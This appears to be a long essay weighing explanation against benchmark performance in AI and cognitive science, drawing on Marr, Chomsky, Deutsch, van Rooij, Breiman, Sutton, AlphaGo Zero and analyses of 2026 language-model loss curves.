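1. The computational theory covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds prices, and it adds them rather than multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not matter, and neither should paying for them in two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price.
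2. The next level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm it follows. The register might use Arabic numerals, add the digits from the right and carry when a column exceeds 9. Roman numerals would need a different procedure.
3. The last level is the hardware. A child with a pencil can follow the same procedure as the register's circuits.

The expectations about bills don't quite define addition, although Marr says they do as a matter of mathematics. A register that charged the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the prices would satisfy all of them, and would sell two one-dollar items for $1.26. If we also require that *n* one-cent items cost *n* cents, only addition is left, at least for prices in whole cents. Nobody could have found this gap in a circuit diagram. It is easy to find and repair here because the theory states what the register must compute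 and why.

The levels are only loosely connected, so a mistake at one need not ruin the others. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed two successive algorithms for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments on people counted against the earlier algorithm and favoured the later one, while the theory of what either had to compute stayed the same. (The scheme itself took time to settle. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), a working paper, has four levels.)

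This durability is central to Marr's case. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Marr, 1977), a short statement of his views, he required a result in AI to include a well-defined problem, a computational theory of it, an algorithm, and a demonstration that the algorithm works. A benchmark record lasts only until someone beats it, but Marr wrote that once someone has established the theory, "it never has to be done again".

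He was therefore critical of programs that merely behaved like people, such as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. More controversially, he included the "production systems" that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used to model human problem-solving, describing them as mechanisms "whose only recommendation is that they cannot do something we cannot do". He also disagreed with McCarthy about chess. He thought it was a bad place to start because human skill at the game seemed to rest on a huge store of knowledge. He preferred to start with abilities that people exercise fluently and without thinking, such as sight.

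### Problems without a compact theory

Marr also raised a serious objection to his own programme in his 1977 paper. Some problems have a clean theory of what to compute, which he called a Type 1 theory. For example, mathematicians understand the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, independently of the digital algorithms and optical devices that compute it. But other problems may be solvable only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". Marr called this a Type 2 theory.

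Marr's candidate for Type 2 was protein folding. Many forces act on a protein as it folds, and the few that are decisive change from moment to moment. A simplified theory has to ignore some of the forces, so it will fail if most of them are crucial at some stage. The most promising work in 1977 simulated the molecule in detail. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the final shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them, and no compact theory of folding preceded it. That fits Marr's guess but doesn't prove it, since a network can also succeed on a problem that has a simple theory nobody has found.

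Marr regarded the two types as ends of a spectrum and expected to find a good deal of Type 2 in the brain. Evolution added new abilities one at a time, whenever they helped an animal survive, so they need not all rest on one principle.

If intelligence as a whole is of Type 2, researchers who put explanation first could spend their careers looking for principles that do not exist. They would have no way to know they should stop, because, as Marr pointed out, failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that there isn't one. Measured performance would also matter much more, and a defender of benchmarks could quote Marr's remark that a Type 2 program's "only possible virtue might be that it works".

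Neat theories would become less trustworthy too. The psychologist Bela Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if they differ in certain simple statistics. The idea fitted much of the data, but Julesz then found textures that differ in these statistics and still look alike. Marr thought people rely on a messy collection of grouping processes, which the statistics only approximate. He suspected that an abstract theory of English grammar might be a similar approximation.

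Explanation would still be possible, but it would be longer and more local. Researchers would have to identify the processes one by one and work out what each contributes. Marr expected the details of implementation to be informative in such cases. Such an explanation would not carry over easily from one system to another, whereas the theory of addition applies to both the cash register and the child. If both brains and trained networks are collections of special processes, a full account of one might explain little about the other.

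Marr had a partial answer to this worry. In a late chapter of *Vision* (Marr, 1982), he discusses Berthold Horn, who derived equations for recovering an object's shape from its shading. People are poor at this task and may use crude assumptions that are often false. Marr still thought Horn's theory was probably indispensable for discovering the "poor man's version" that people use. His answer seems right where a problem has a clean theory and the brain takes shortcuts, but it doesn't help where no clean theory exists.

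He advised researchers to work on problems that probably have Type 1 theories. This is sensible, but repeated success on such problems would provide little evidence about the rest of intelligence. Most of his own examples came from the early stages of vision. He admitted that these were probably the easier problems and gave that as the reason for studying them first.

### Falling leaves and dancing bees

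Marr counted Noam Chomsky's account of English syntax as a computational theory, though he had doubts about its type. Chomsky's case for explanation concerns what counts as success in science. At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the success of statistical models of language. Chomsky replied that the models' builders had a notion of success that was new in the history of science. *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* quotes a transcript in which he says this notion "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data."

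According to a press report quoted in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, Chomsky compared such researchers to someone who produces a statistical simulation of a bee's dance without asking why the bee dances. He had made the comparison at greater length in an October 2010 lecture, excerpted in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*. Physicists, he said, look for the laws of motion by doing experiments, including thought experiments like Galileo's, rather than by filming falling leaves and running a massive statistical analysis on the tapes. Bee researchers likewise use "highly contrived, very intricate experiments" instead of a library of bee videos.

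Gravity, air resistance and wind all affect a falling leaf, and an experimenter deliberately separates their effects. A model that fitted films of falling leaves well enough could predict how the next leaf will fall without separating them, but it might then be useless for predicting how an iron ball will fall.

Chomsky's 1957 objection to one kind of statistical language model works in a similar way. English speakers say "I never, ever, ever fiddle around" but "She never, ever, ever fiddles around", however many times they repeat "ever". A model that chooses each word based only on a fixed number of preceding words can't use the subject to choose the verb form if there are enough repetitions. Long runs of "ever" are rare, so this mistake would hardly affect the model's average accuracy on ordinary text. But a linguist who constructs such a sentence deliberately can see that the model has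 no general way to connect a verb with its subject. Norvig points out that the objection applies only to models of this kind, but average accuracy can hide general failures in other models too.

Mark Liberman, a linguist who studied under Chomsky and wrote both posts, thinks the comparison conflates a claim about the goal of science with a claim about its methods. He largely accepts that the goal is explanation but rejects the claim about methods, citing the history of bee research.

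Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for work on bee communication, began studying bees because of a flawed experiment. A distinguished scientist had concluded from a contrived laboratory test that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch knew how bees respond to brightly coloured flowers in the field, and thought it more likely that the scientist was wrong. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee divided its time among its tasks over the 25 days of its life. In 2005 another group tracked 17 bees with radar transponders to measure how well they followed the directions in a dance. Liberman thinks bee science suffered from too little data, and suspects that its practitioners would have been delighted with tracks of millions of bees.

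Later work on people gives his side some support. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) reviews experiments in which more natural conditions changed the result. In one, people made very different moral judgements about a runaway trolley in virtual reality than they did in writing. A theory based only on the written version might have explained only how people respond to short stories.

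Liberman is right about the methods, but his examples don't refute much of Chomsky's point about goals. Lindauer kept his records to learn how a hive divides its labour. The radar study measured the effect of a dance that von Frisch had already interpreted. In both cases an explanatory question determined which data to collect, so the data were hardly "unanalyzed". Chomsky can fairly say that fitting data is not enough for scientific success, but it doesn't follow that statistical models are useless to science. Language Log compares them to the microscope and the telescope, which also showed people patterns they had no theory of.

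### Asking for an explanation nobody has

Chomsky's argument would stand even if statistical methods produced a machine as intelligent as a person, because such a machine might still explain nothing about intelligence. In "Creative Blocks", an October 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, David Deutsch made the riskier argument that engineers will not reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) until someone explains how minds create knowledge.

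Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible, because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks programs lack creativity, by which he means the ability to produce new explanations. He compares two requests to a programmer. A customer who wants a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit can list the correct output for every input, and any program that matches the list will do. If the customer instead wants a program that produces a new explanation of dark matter, a list of acceptable explanations won't work, because the customer has already thought of everything on it.

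He adds that a behavioural test, such as Alan Turing's proposal that judges try to tell a program from a person in conversation, gives no clue how to build a program that passes. Engineers could not automate the test to evolve better programs either, because the judges need the ability they are testing for. He concludes that AGI requires "nothing less than a breakthrough in philosophy", and that better performance at existing tasks will not lead to it.

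The argument is weakest where it moves from specifying answers to recognising them. Someone who cannot list good answers may still recognise one. In mathematics a computer can do the recognising, because checking a formal proof is mechanical even when finding it is very hard. By 2026 AI systems had found proofs that mathematicians had long looked for, and nobody had written those proofs into a specification. No program can check an explanation of dark matter as reliably as a proof, which makes it harder to train a system on such problems. But this does not show that a theory of creativity has to come first, since natural selection produced human creativity without a theory or a creative judge.

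At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Deutsch whether a future language model would change his mind if it solved quantum gravity and could say why it had chosen the problem and how it had worked on it. Deutsch agreed that it would. His answer is consistent with the essay, which denied that tests show how to build an AGI but did not deny that people could recognise one. However, it means that building such a model without a prior theory would refute the essay's main claim. The mathematical results do not meet his standard, because a proof need not explain anything and Altman's question was about physics. But they make it harder to maintain that training on performance can produce nothing new.

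In his argument, explanation is valuable only as a necessary step towards AGI. If engineers build AGI without it, anyone who still wants to put explanation first will need another reason.

### Building a mind and explaining one

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives such a reason. As late as 1983, Herbert Simon gave AI two goals: to make computers do smart things and to simulate people "so that we can find out how humans work". Van Rooij and colleagues want to recover the second goal. They accept that cognition is a form of computation but reject what they call "makeism", the view that anyone who builds cognition can thereby explain it.

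Their sorting example shows why that view is doubtful. A computer can put the numbers 3, 1 and 2 in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are out of order, or by taking each number in turn and inserting it where it belongs. Both procedures return 1, 2, 3, and either could run on a computer, in a brain, through water pipes or among a group of people passing notes. With ten procedures and five kinds of hardware, there are up to fifty theories of how a given sorter works. Its output is consistent with all of them, so building one sorter does not tell us how another one sorts.

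Their alternative is to test theories of mind with the mathematics of computation, without building anything. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people revise their beliefs by comparing every combination of beliefs they might keep or drop. With 50 beliefs there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need 13 days. With 100 beliefs it would need about 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no method can avoid this sort of growth. People do revise their beliefs, so the psychologist has to change the theory, and may learn something from finding the smallest change that works.

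Marr would have agreed with much of this, but he gave building programs a larger role. He moved to MIT because he thought the best way to discover what is difficult about a task is to attempt it. If physiologists really understood how the brain recognises a hand, he argued, they should be able to program a computer to do it. He took the lack of such a program as a sign that something was missing from the explanation, though he didn't think a working program would prove the explanation right.

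### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that nobody will build a human-like mind with machine learning in the foreseeable future. They offer a proof about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has flawless data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future.

Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviours, a smaller set *B*ₛ contains the ones a person might show in that situation. Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D*, and has to find a program *A*, of at most a given size *K*, for which

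Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the score for guessing. If people might do either of two things out of eight, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat guessing. It can be very small, provided it shrinks no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n*². Ingenia may fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and it sets a very low bar for being human-like.

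The proof connects it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit. They are promised that either an efficient program of size at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size beats a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. (For *n* = 10,000, that amount could be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.) The task is to say which case holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

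1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method *M* for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give *M* the pairs from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour, with *K* = *k*.
3. Test the program that *M* returns on fresh pairs. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, *M* will very probably have found one that clearly beats guessing. If no program can beat guessing, *M* cannot have found one.
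5. The test scores therefore reveal which case holds, and the whole procedure is fast. Hirahara's result rules that out, so *M* cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong about people in exponentially many situations. If a system seems very human-like, they say, nobody has tested it critically enough. Modelling the mind's abilities separately will not help, because a fast way to model the parts and reassemble them would also be a fast way to model the whole. Cognitive scientists who treat such systems as models of the mind will therefore get a distorted picture of it.

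### Human data or any data

The problem is in step 2, where *D* changes from human behaviour to whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could work on the first distribution and fail on the second. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and the scenes they respond to have the regularities of natural images. A method that exploited such structure could learn to imitate people and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, without any contradiction.

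The proof is valid if AI-by-Learning means learning from any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. But then it shows only that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Cryptographers rely on such functions to hide their inputs.

Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. Its mathematics is not specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no program can learn to classify the photographs. Neural networks have done so since 2012. The same kind of substitution would rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

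Van Rooij and colleagues say that perfect data and a low standard for success make Ingenia's task easier than any real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. Those conditions do make her task easier, but the proof also requires her method to work for every distribution, which no engineer who wants to imitate people needs.

A defender of the theorem could look for a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can carry out very complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so records of what they do might contain arbitrary computations. Guerzhoy doubts that this would save the theorem. Learning may become much easier if the records include the intermediate steps. If they leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, the behaviour is unlearnable for an uninteresting reason. A repaired proof would also have to deal with methods whose built-in assumptions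 happen to suit human data, as those of some image-recognition networks suit photographs.

The objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human minds. It doesn't show that machine learning will produce a human mind, as Guerzhoy says. He also points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026) that results of this kind assume unproved conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If the conjecture is true and no physical process could tractably produce creatures with language, then their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident. This objection is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from samples of behaviour, and evolution didn't work that way.

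In any case, intractability would be an awkward argument for defenders of explanation to use, because it applies to explanation too. *How hard is cognitive science?*, a 2021 paper by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and others, applied the same mathematics to cognitive science. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), a blog post about this line of work, describes an imaginary scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who knows some of a system's inner workings and its behaviour, and must infer a process that explains the behaviour. That inference is also intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this, and say it is why cognitive science has to be slow. But if a worst-case proof does not prevent scientists from explaining the particular minds that exist, it should not prevent engineers from imitating them.

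The sorting example does not depend on the theorem. If engineers built a system that behaved exactly like a person, its behaviour would still not show whether it worked like one. Van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in a 2026 paper. In Radboud University's announcement of the paper, van Rooij warns researchers not to treat AI as "a cheat code". The warning is fair if researchers study only a system's output. But they can also look inside an artificial system and change one part at a time, which they can rarely do with a person.

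## The case for letting performance lead

Van Rooij warned about people who study only a system's output, but the statistician Leo Breiman thought the output was the right place to start. He had spent thirteen years as a consultant, predicting things such as whether a chemical compound contained chlorine, and his clients cared whether the predictions were right. When he joined the Berkeley statistics department in 1980, he found that every article in the leading theoretical journal began by assuming that a particular model had generated the data. He attacked this habit two decades later in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001).

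### Accuracy first, then why

Breiman pictured nature as a box, with a patient's measurements going in one side and whether the patient survives coming out the other. Most statisticians (98%, he guessed) assume that something simple happens inside, such as a weighted sum of the measurements plus noise. They estimate the weights from data and use them to draw conclusions about the patients. The other 2%, along with many people in machine learning, make no such assumption. They look for any procedure that predicts the outcome from the measurements, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases.

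Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions describe their model, and describe nature only if the model resembles it. The usual checks are bad at detecting when it does not. When he simulated data with seven predictors and a curved relationship, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. Several models can also pass the checks at once. There are 142,506 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and Breiman found that many of the resulting equations usually come within 1% of the best one, each implying that different predictors matter.

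One of Breiman's examples used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. He compared logistic regression, a standard medical model for yes-or-no outcomes, with his own method, the random forest. A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which makes a prediction by following a sequence of questions about the patient. The method builds each tree from a different random sample of patients and chooses each question using a random selection of the measurements. The forest then predicts whatever most of its trees predict. Nobody can follow a hundred trees at once, so Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability.

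To find out which measurements the forest relied on, he took the patients a tree had not been trained on, shuffled the values of one measurement among them, and counted how many more mistakes the tree made. Shuffling measurements 12 and 17 added the most mistakes, whereas logistic regression had identified 7 and 11 as the most important.

| Method | Patients misclassified |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
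| Logistic regression, all 19 measurements | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, measurements 7 and 11 only | 22.9% |
| Random forest, all 19 measurements | 12.3% |
| Random forest, measurement 12 only | 14.3% |
| Logistic regression, measurement 12 only | 15.7% |

The two measurements that logistic regression singled out predict worse than assuming that everybody lives. Logistic regression is more accurate with measurement 12 alone than with all nineteen. The opaque method had identified a useful measurement that the transparent one missed, and a doctor could then use it in a simple model. The evidence is weak, though. The gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is only eight patients, and Breiman seems to have picked out measurement 12 using the same patients he later tested it on, which makes the result look better than it is.

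He wanted explanations as well as predictions. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

In a reply printed in the journal, the statistician David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many fewer cancers there would be if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. No test set contains those cases, so the forecaster needs some idea of the underlying process. Breiman quoted this passage and answered "I agree", though he thought Cox was wrong to confine the algorithmic approach to short-term forecasts.

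Bradley Efron, who wrote that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes", asked in what sense measurement 12 was important. Breiman admitted that the word had no satisfactory theoretical definition. In Woodward's terms, shuffling a measurement intervenes on the forest and not on the patients, so it shows what the forest's predictions depend on, but not whether a drug that altered measurement 12 would keep anyone alive. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causal reasoning, recalls in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he first took Breiman to be separating models that describe data, which would include the forest, from models of the process that generates them.

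### What scientists publish

Chomsky said that counting the approximation of data as success was new in the history of science. Norvig's reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, draws on Breiman and checks this claim against what scientists publish. Norvig picked an article at random from the then-current issue of *Science*, which described a new electrode for organic light-emitting diodes and reported an efficiency of 54%. He then went through the rest of the issue, an issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science. He concluded that every item was more about "accurately modeling the world" than about "providing insight", though all of them had some theoretical insight.

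This is poor evidence, and Norvig warns readers that he may be biased. He had a stake in the answer and did all the sorting himself, without a rule. The electrode paper is also a poor example of fitting a model to data, since its authors built something and measured how well it worked. And counting articles cannot show what purpose their descriptions serve.

A single clear case would do more against a claim about the whole history of science. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of the visible lines in hydrogen's spectrum:

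wavelength = 364.5 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4) nanometres

With *n* = 3, Balmer's formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of the red line. Physicists counted the formula as a success before Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom explained why it worked. This supports Norvig, but the formula was also short enough to give Bohr something definite to derive. A network with a billion numerical settings can fit its data just as closely without giving a theorist anything like that to work from.

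Norvig has a better argument about language itself. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, but somebody once wrote "It quaked her bowels". A grammar that sorts sentences into correct and incorrect can either reject this one, and be wrong about what English speakers do, or allow it, and often let in many sentences that no speaker would accept. A probabilistic model can treat the usage as rare. If English is graded in this way, linguists who insisted on a simple theory were explaining a language more regular than English, and they could have found this out by checking how well the theory fitted real text.

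Chomsky answers that linguists should explain the knowledge in speakers' heads, and that usage is only evidence about that knowledge. This is a reasonable aim, but a linguist who sets aside sentences that don't fit the theory as mere usage still has to say which observations would count against it.

### Keeping score

The statistician David Donoho wrote in 2017 that the fields in which machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that have applied the common task framework systematically. Campolo's commentary on benchmarking, *State-of-the-Art* (2025), quotes him and suggests how the framework might have had this effect. AI researchers were quarrelsome, and outsiders had little reason to trust them. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, wrote of the "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers" who worked on speech recognition. Scores on withheld data let researchers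 settle disputes that could otherwise have continued indefinitely. Researchers also enjoyed the process. Liberman, whose history of the framework Campolo follows, compares repeated training and testing to gambling and calls it "addictive".

Donoho's observation does not show that the framework caused the successes. The framework and programs that learn from labelled examples both need a task with a large supply of cases, each with a known right answer. Fields that have such tasks will tend to have both the framework and the successes, even if the framework contributes nothing. Following one field over time would be a fairer test. Speech recognition improved greatly after DARPA's evaluations began, but computers also became much faster in those years.

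Still, the framework probably helped. A researcher who learns within the hour that an idea has failed can try another the same day. Model rankings also largely carried over from one dataset to another, so an improvement on one benchmark was often an improvement elsewhere.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, concludes from the record of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually overtake specialised ones. His argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) starts from the falling price of computation. During a typical research project, the amount available hardly changes, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This works for a while, but over a slightly longer period far more computation becomes available, which the two general methods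 he names, search and learning, can use. Sutton also argues that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a DARPA speech competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, and he says statistical methods beat them. Vision researchers used to search pictures for edges and for "generalized cylinders", simple solids that can be combined into more complex shapes. Marr had relied on both ideas. According to Sutton, modern networks use neither and perform much better.

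Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon program that met DARPA's targets in 1976, used both of the approaches that Sutton contrasts. It combined hand-built knowledge of pronunciation and grammar in one large network and then searched that network. Sutton is still right about where the field went afterwards.

Sutton's explanation for the pattern is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and he thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. Marr would have called these Type 2 problems. Sutton is betting that nearly all of intelligence is of this type, except the procedures by which a mind learns, which he thinks are general enough for people to write down. This leaves less room for explanation than Marr wanted, but researchers could still hope to explain how minds learn, even if they gave up on a simple account of what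 minds know.

### Building as a way of understanding

Some defenders of performance would deny that they have given up understanding. When the physicist Richard Feynman died in 1988, the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand" was on his blackboard. Engineers like to quote it, often as if it also meant that they understand whatever they can create. That does not follow, and people did bake bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive.

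What builders understand about a system depends on which parts they had to design. The programmers of a 1989 chess program could predict the effects of changing its search or its evaluation of positions. The builders of a neural network can predict some effects of changing its layout or training procedure, but not the effects of changing the steps inside the finished network, which nobody designed. Norvig suggests that they can still learn about the network from outside, by examining where it succeeds and fails and how fast it improves with more data.

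Building a system can also settle a theoretical question by showing what is enough for a task. In 1957 Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He argued that no English speaker had ever encountered either sentence or any part of one, yet the first is grammatical and the second is not. He took this to count against statistical models of word order. In 2001 Fernando Pereira trained a fairly simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it gave the first sentence a probability 200,000 times that of the second. Norvig was concerned that Chomsky's sentence might have appeared in the newspapers, so he repeated the test with a cruder model and books published between 1800 and 1954. He still found a factor of about 10,000.

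Nobody learned from this how English speakers tell the two sentences apart. But a working program can show that something claimed to be impossible is possible, or that a proposed mechanism is unnecessary. The chess programs in Edmonton solved Berliner's endgame without a global strategy, which showed that the task didn't require one. That is a fact about the task that people who only theorised about it had got wrong.

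### McCarthy's forecast about Go

McCarthy thought that Go would expose the limits of computer chess. In his 1989 talk, he estimated that the best chess program was about three levels behind Kasparov, while the best Go program was twenty levels behind the Go champion. A chess player typically has around 35 legal moves and a Go player around 250, so looking four plies ahead means examining about 1.5 million lines in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go. McCarthy concluded that a Go program should first identify small groups of stones, then search and evaluate each group separately. (He believed at the time that chess players consider the position as a whole, but he had changed his mind by 1997.) He expected Go to need investigations "of a totally different kind" from those in computer chess.

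In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. It had learned from about 30 million positions in games between skilled people. Its programmers had also supplied some knowledge of Go, such as how to count the empty points next to each group of stones. They removed both kinds of help from its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began in 2017 with little more than the rules and taught itself as follows:

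1. A neural network takes in the whole board. It gives each possible move a probability *p*, and estimates the result of the game as a number *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win).
2. A search explores lines of play, favouring moves to which the network gives a high probability, and uses *v* to judge the positions it reaches. The share of the search that goes to each move provides a second, usually better, set of probabilities, π.
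3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way until it reaches a result *z*.
4. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller (a further term, omitted here, keeps its settings from growing too large):

(*z* − *v*)² − [π₁ log *p*₁ + π₂ log *p*₂ + …]

The first part moves the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the second moves its probabilities towards those of the search. The improved network then improves the next search, and the cycle repeats. After three days of this, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A generalised version, AlphaZero, then learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program.

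McCarthy was right that the methods of computer chess would not be enough for Go, and right to value selective search. AlphaZero examined roughly a thousandth as many chess positions per second as Stockfish, because its network directed the search toward promising moves. This resembled the forward pruning that chess programmers had abandoned around 1969, and it now made programs stronger. But DeepMind's researchers did not develop it by studying how people choose which moves to consider, and their Go program improved when they stopped training it on human games.

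The designers of AlphaGo Zero did not build in McCarthy's specific proposal, a component that divides the board into groups and searches them separately. The network may have learned its own way to represent groups, but if so, programs of this kind do not always do it well. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won fourteen of fifteen games against KataGo, an open-source program that works on similar principles. He exploited its tendency to misjudge large ring-shaped groups, a weakness that another computer program had found.

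### Debts to brains and animals

Defenders of explanation can point to cases where brain research helped engineers. The usual example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every place in a picture. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at a particular angle and place, while others respond to such an edge anywhere in a small region. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modelled on the two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and a much larger one won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Sutton himself lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision networks kept.

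An engineer might have reached the convolutional design without research on cats, because a face is still a face wherever it appears in a picture. The design also turned out to be unnecessary. In 2020, researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how to relate them. It did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, and slightly better when first trained on 300 million.

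That is the pattern Sutton describes, but it also suggests that the borrowed idea was worth having. Few researchers in 2012 had hundreds of millions of labelled pictures or the computing power to train on them. Without convolution, they would probably have had to wait years longer for good image recognition.

Another case is Sutton's own work with Andrew Barto on temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects an earlier prediction using a later one. They drew on psychologists' models of how animals learn to expect food after a signal. In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon used the method to teach itself to play backgammon nearly as well as the best players. Using psychology this way is consistent with the bitter lesson, because Sutton objects to building what minds know into programs, and the psychologists were studying how animals learn.

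The record Sutton cites cannot show that an approach based on understanding minds would have been slower with equal support. When a method starts to win, people and money move to it, which partly explains its later wins. Norvig worked on logical rules for language for about fourteen years before he turned to probabilities, and he saw everyone around him make the same change and nobody go back. This is some evidence that the statistical methods were better, but it also means that few people were left to find out what the rules could do on faster computers.

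Programs became superhuman at chess and Go, and very good at recognising speech, before anyone had an accepted theory of how people do these things. This is strong evidence against the view that such theories had to come first, but it leaves open whether they would be worth having for other reasons.

### What drove the gains of 2026

Language models are the largest case of progress without a prior theory of the mind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the field uses many techniques, but that they mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process", training a system to predict a very large body of data.

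Researchers measure this ability by the probabilities that a model gives to the words, or pieces of words, that actually come next in a text it has not seen. If it gives the *N* correct pieces probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Perplexity is also called the pretraining loss, because it measures a model after its first stage of training. Lower perplexity is better, and the formula has no term for grammar, meaning or how people read.

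In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the figures by the evaluation group METR, reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as computation grows, would have suggested a slowdown.

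The cause of the steep part of the curve is unsettled. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the steep growth comes from delayed research and may not last, but it may last if AI is now speeding up the research. The curve alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

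Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a system can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises solving problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which rely on that stage.

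Two broad capability indices show no break matching the recent one in loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computation, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from 机器之心, says this surprised people in the industry, who had assumed higher figures. Kaplan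 still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

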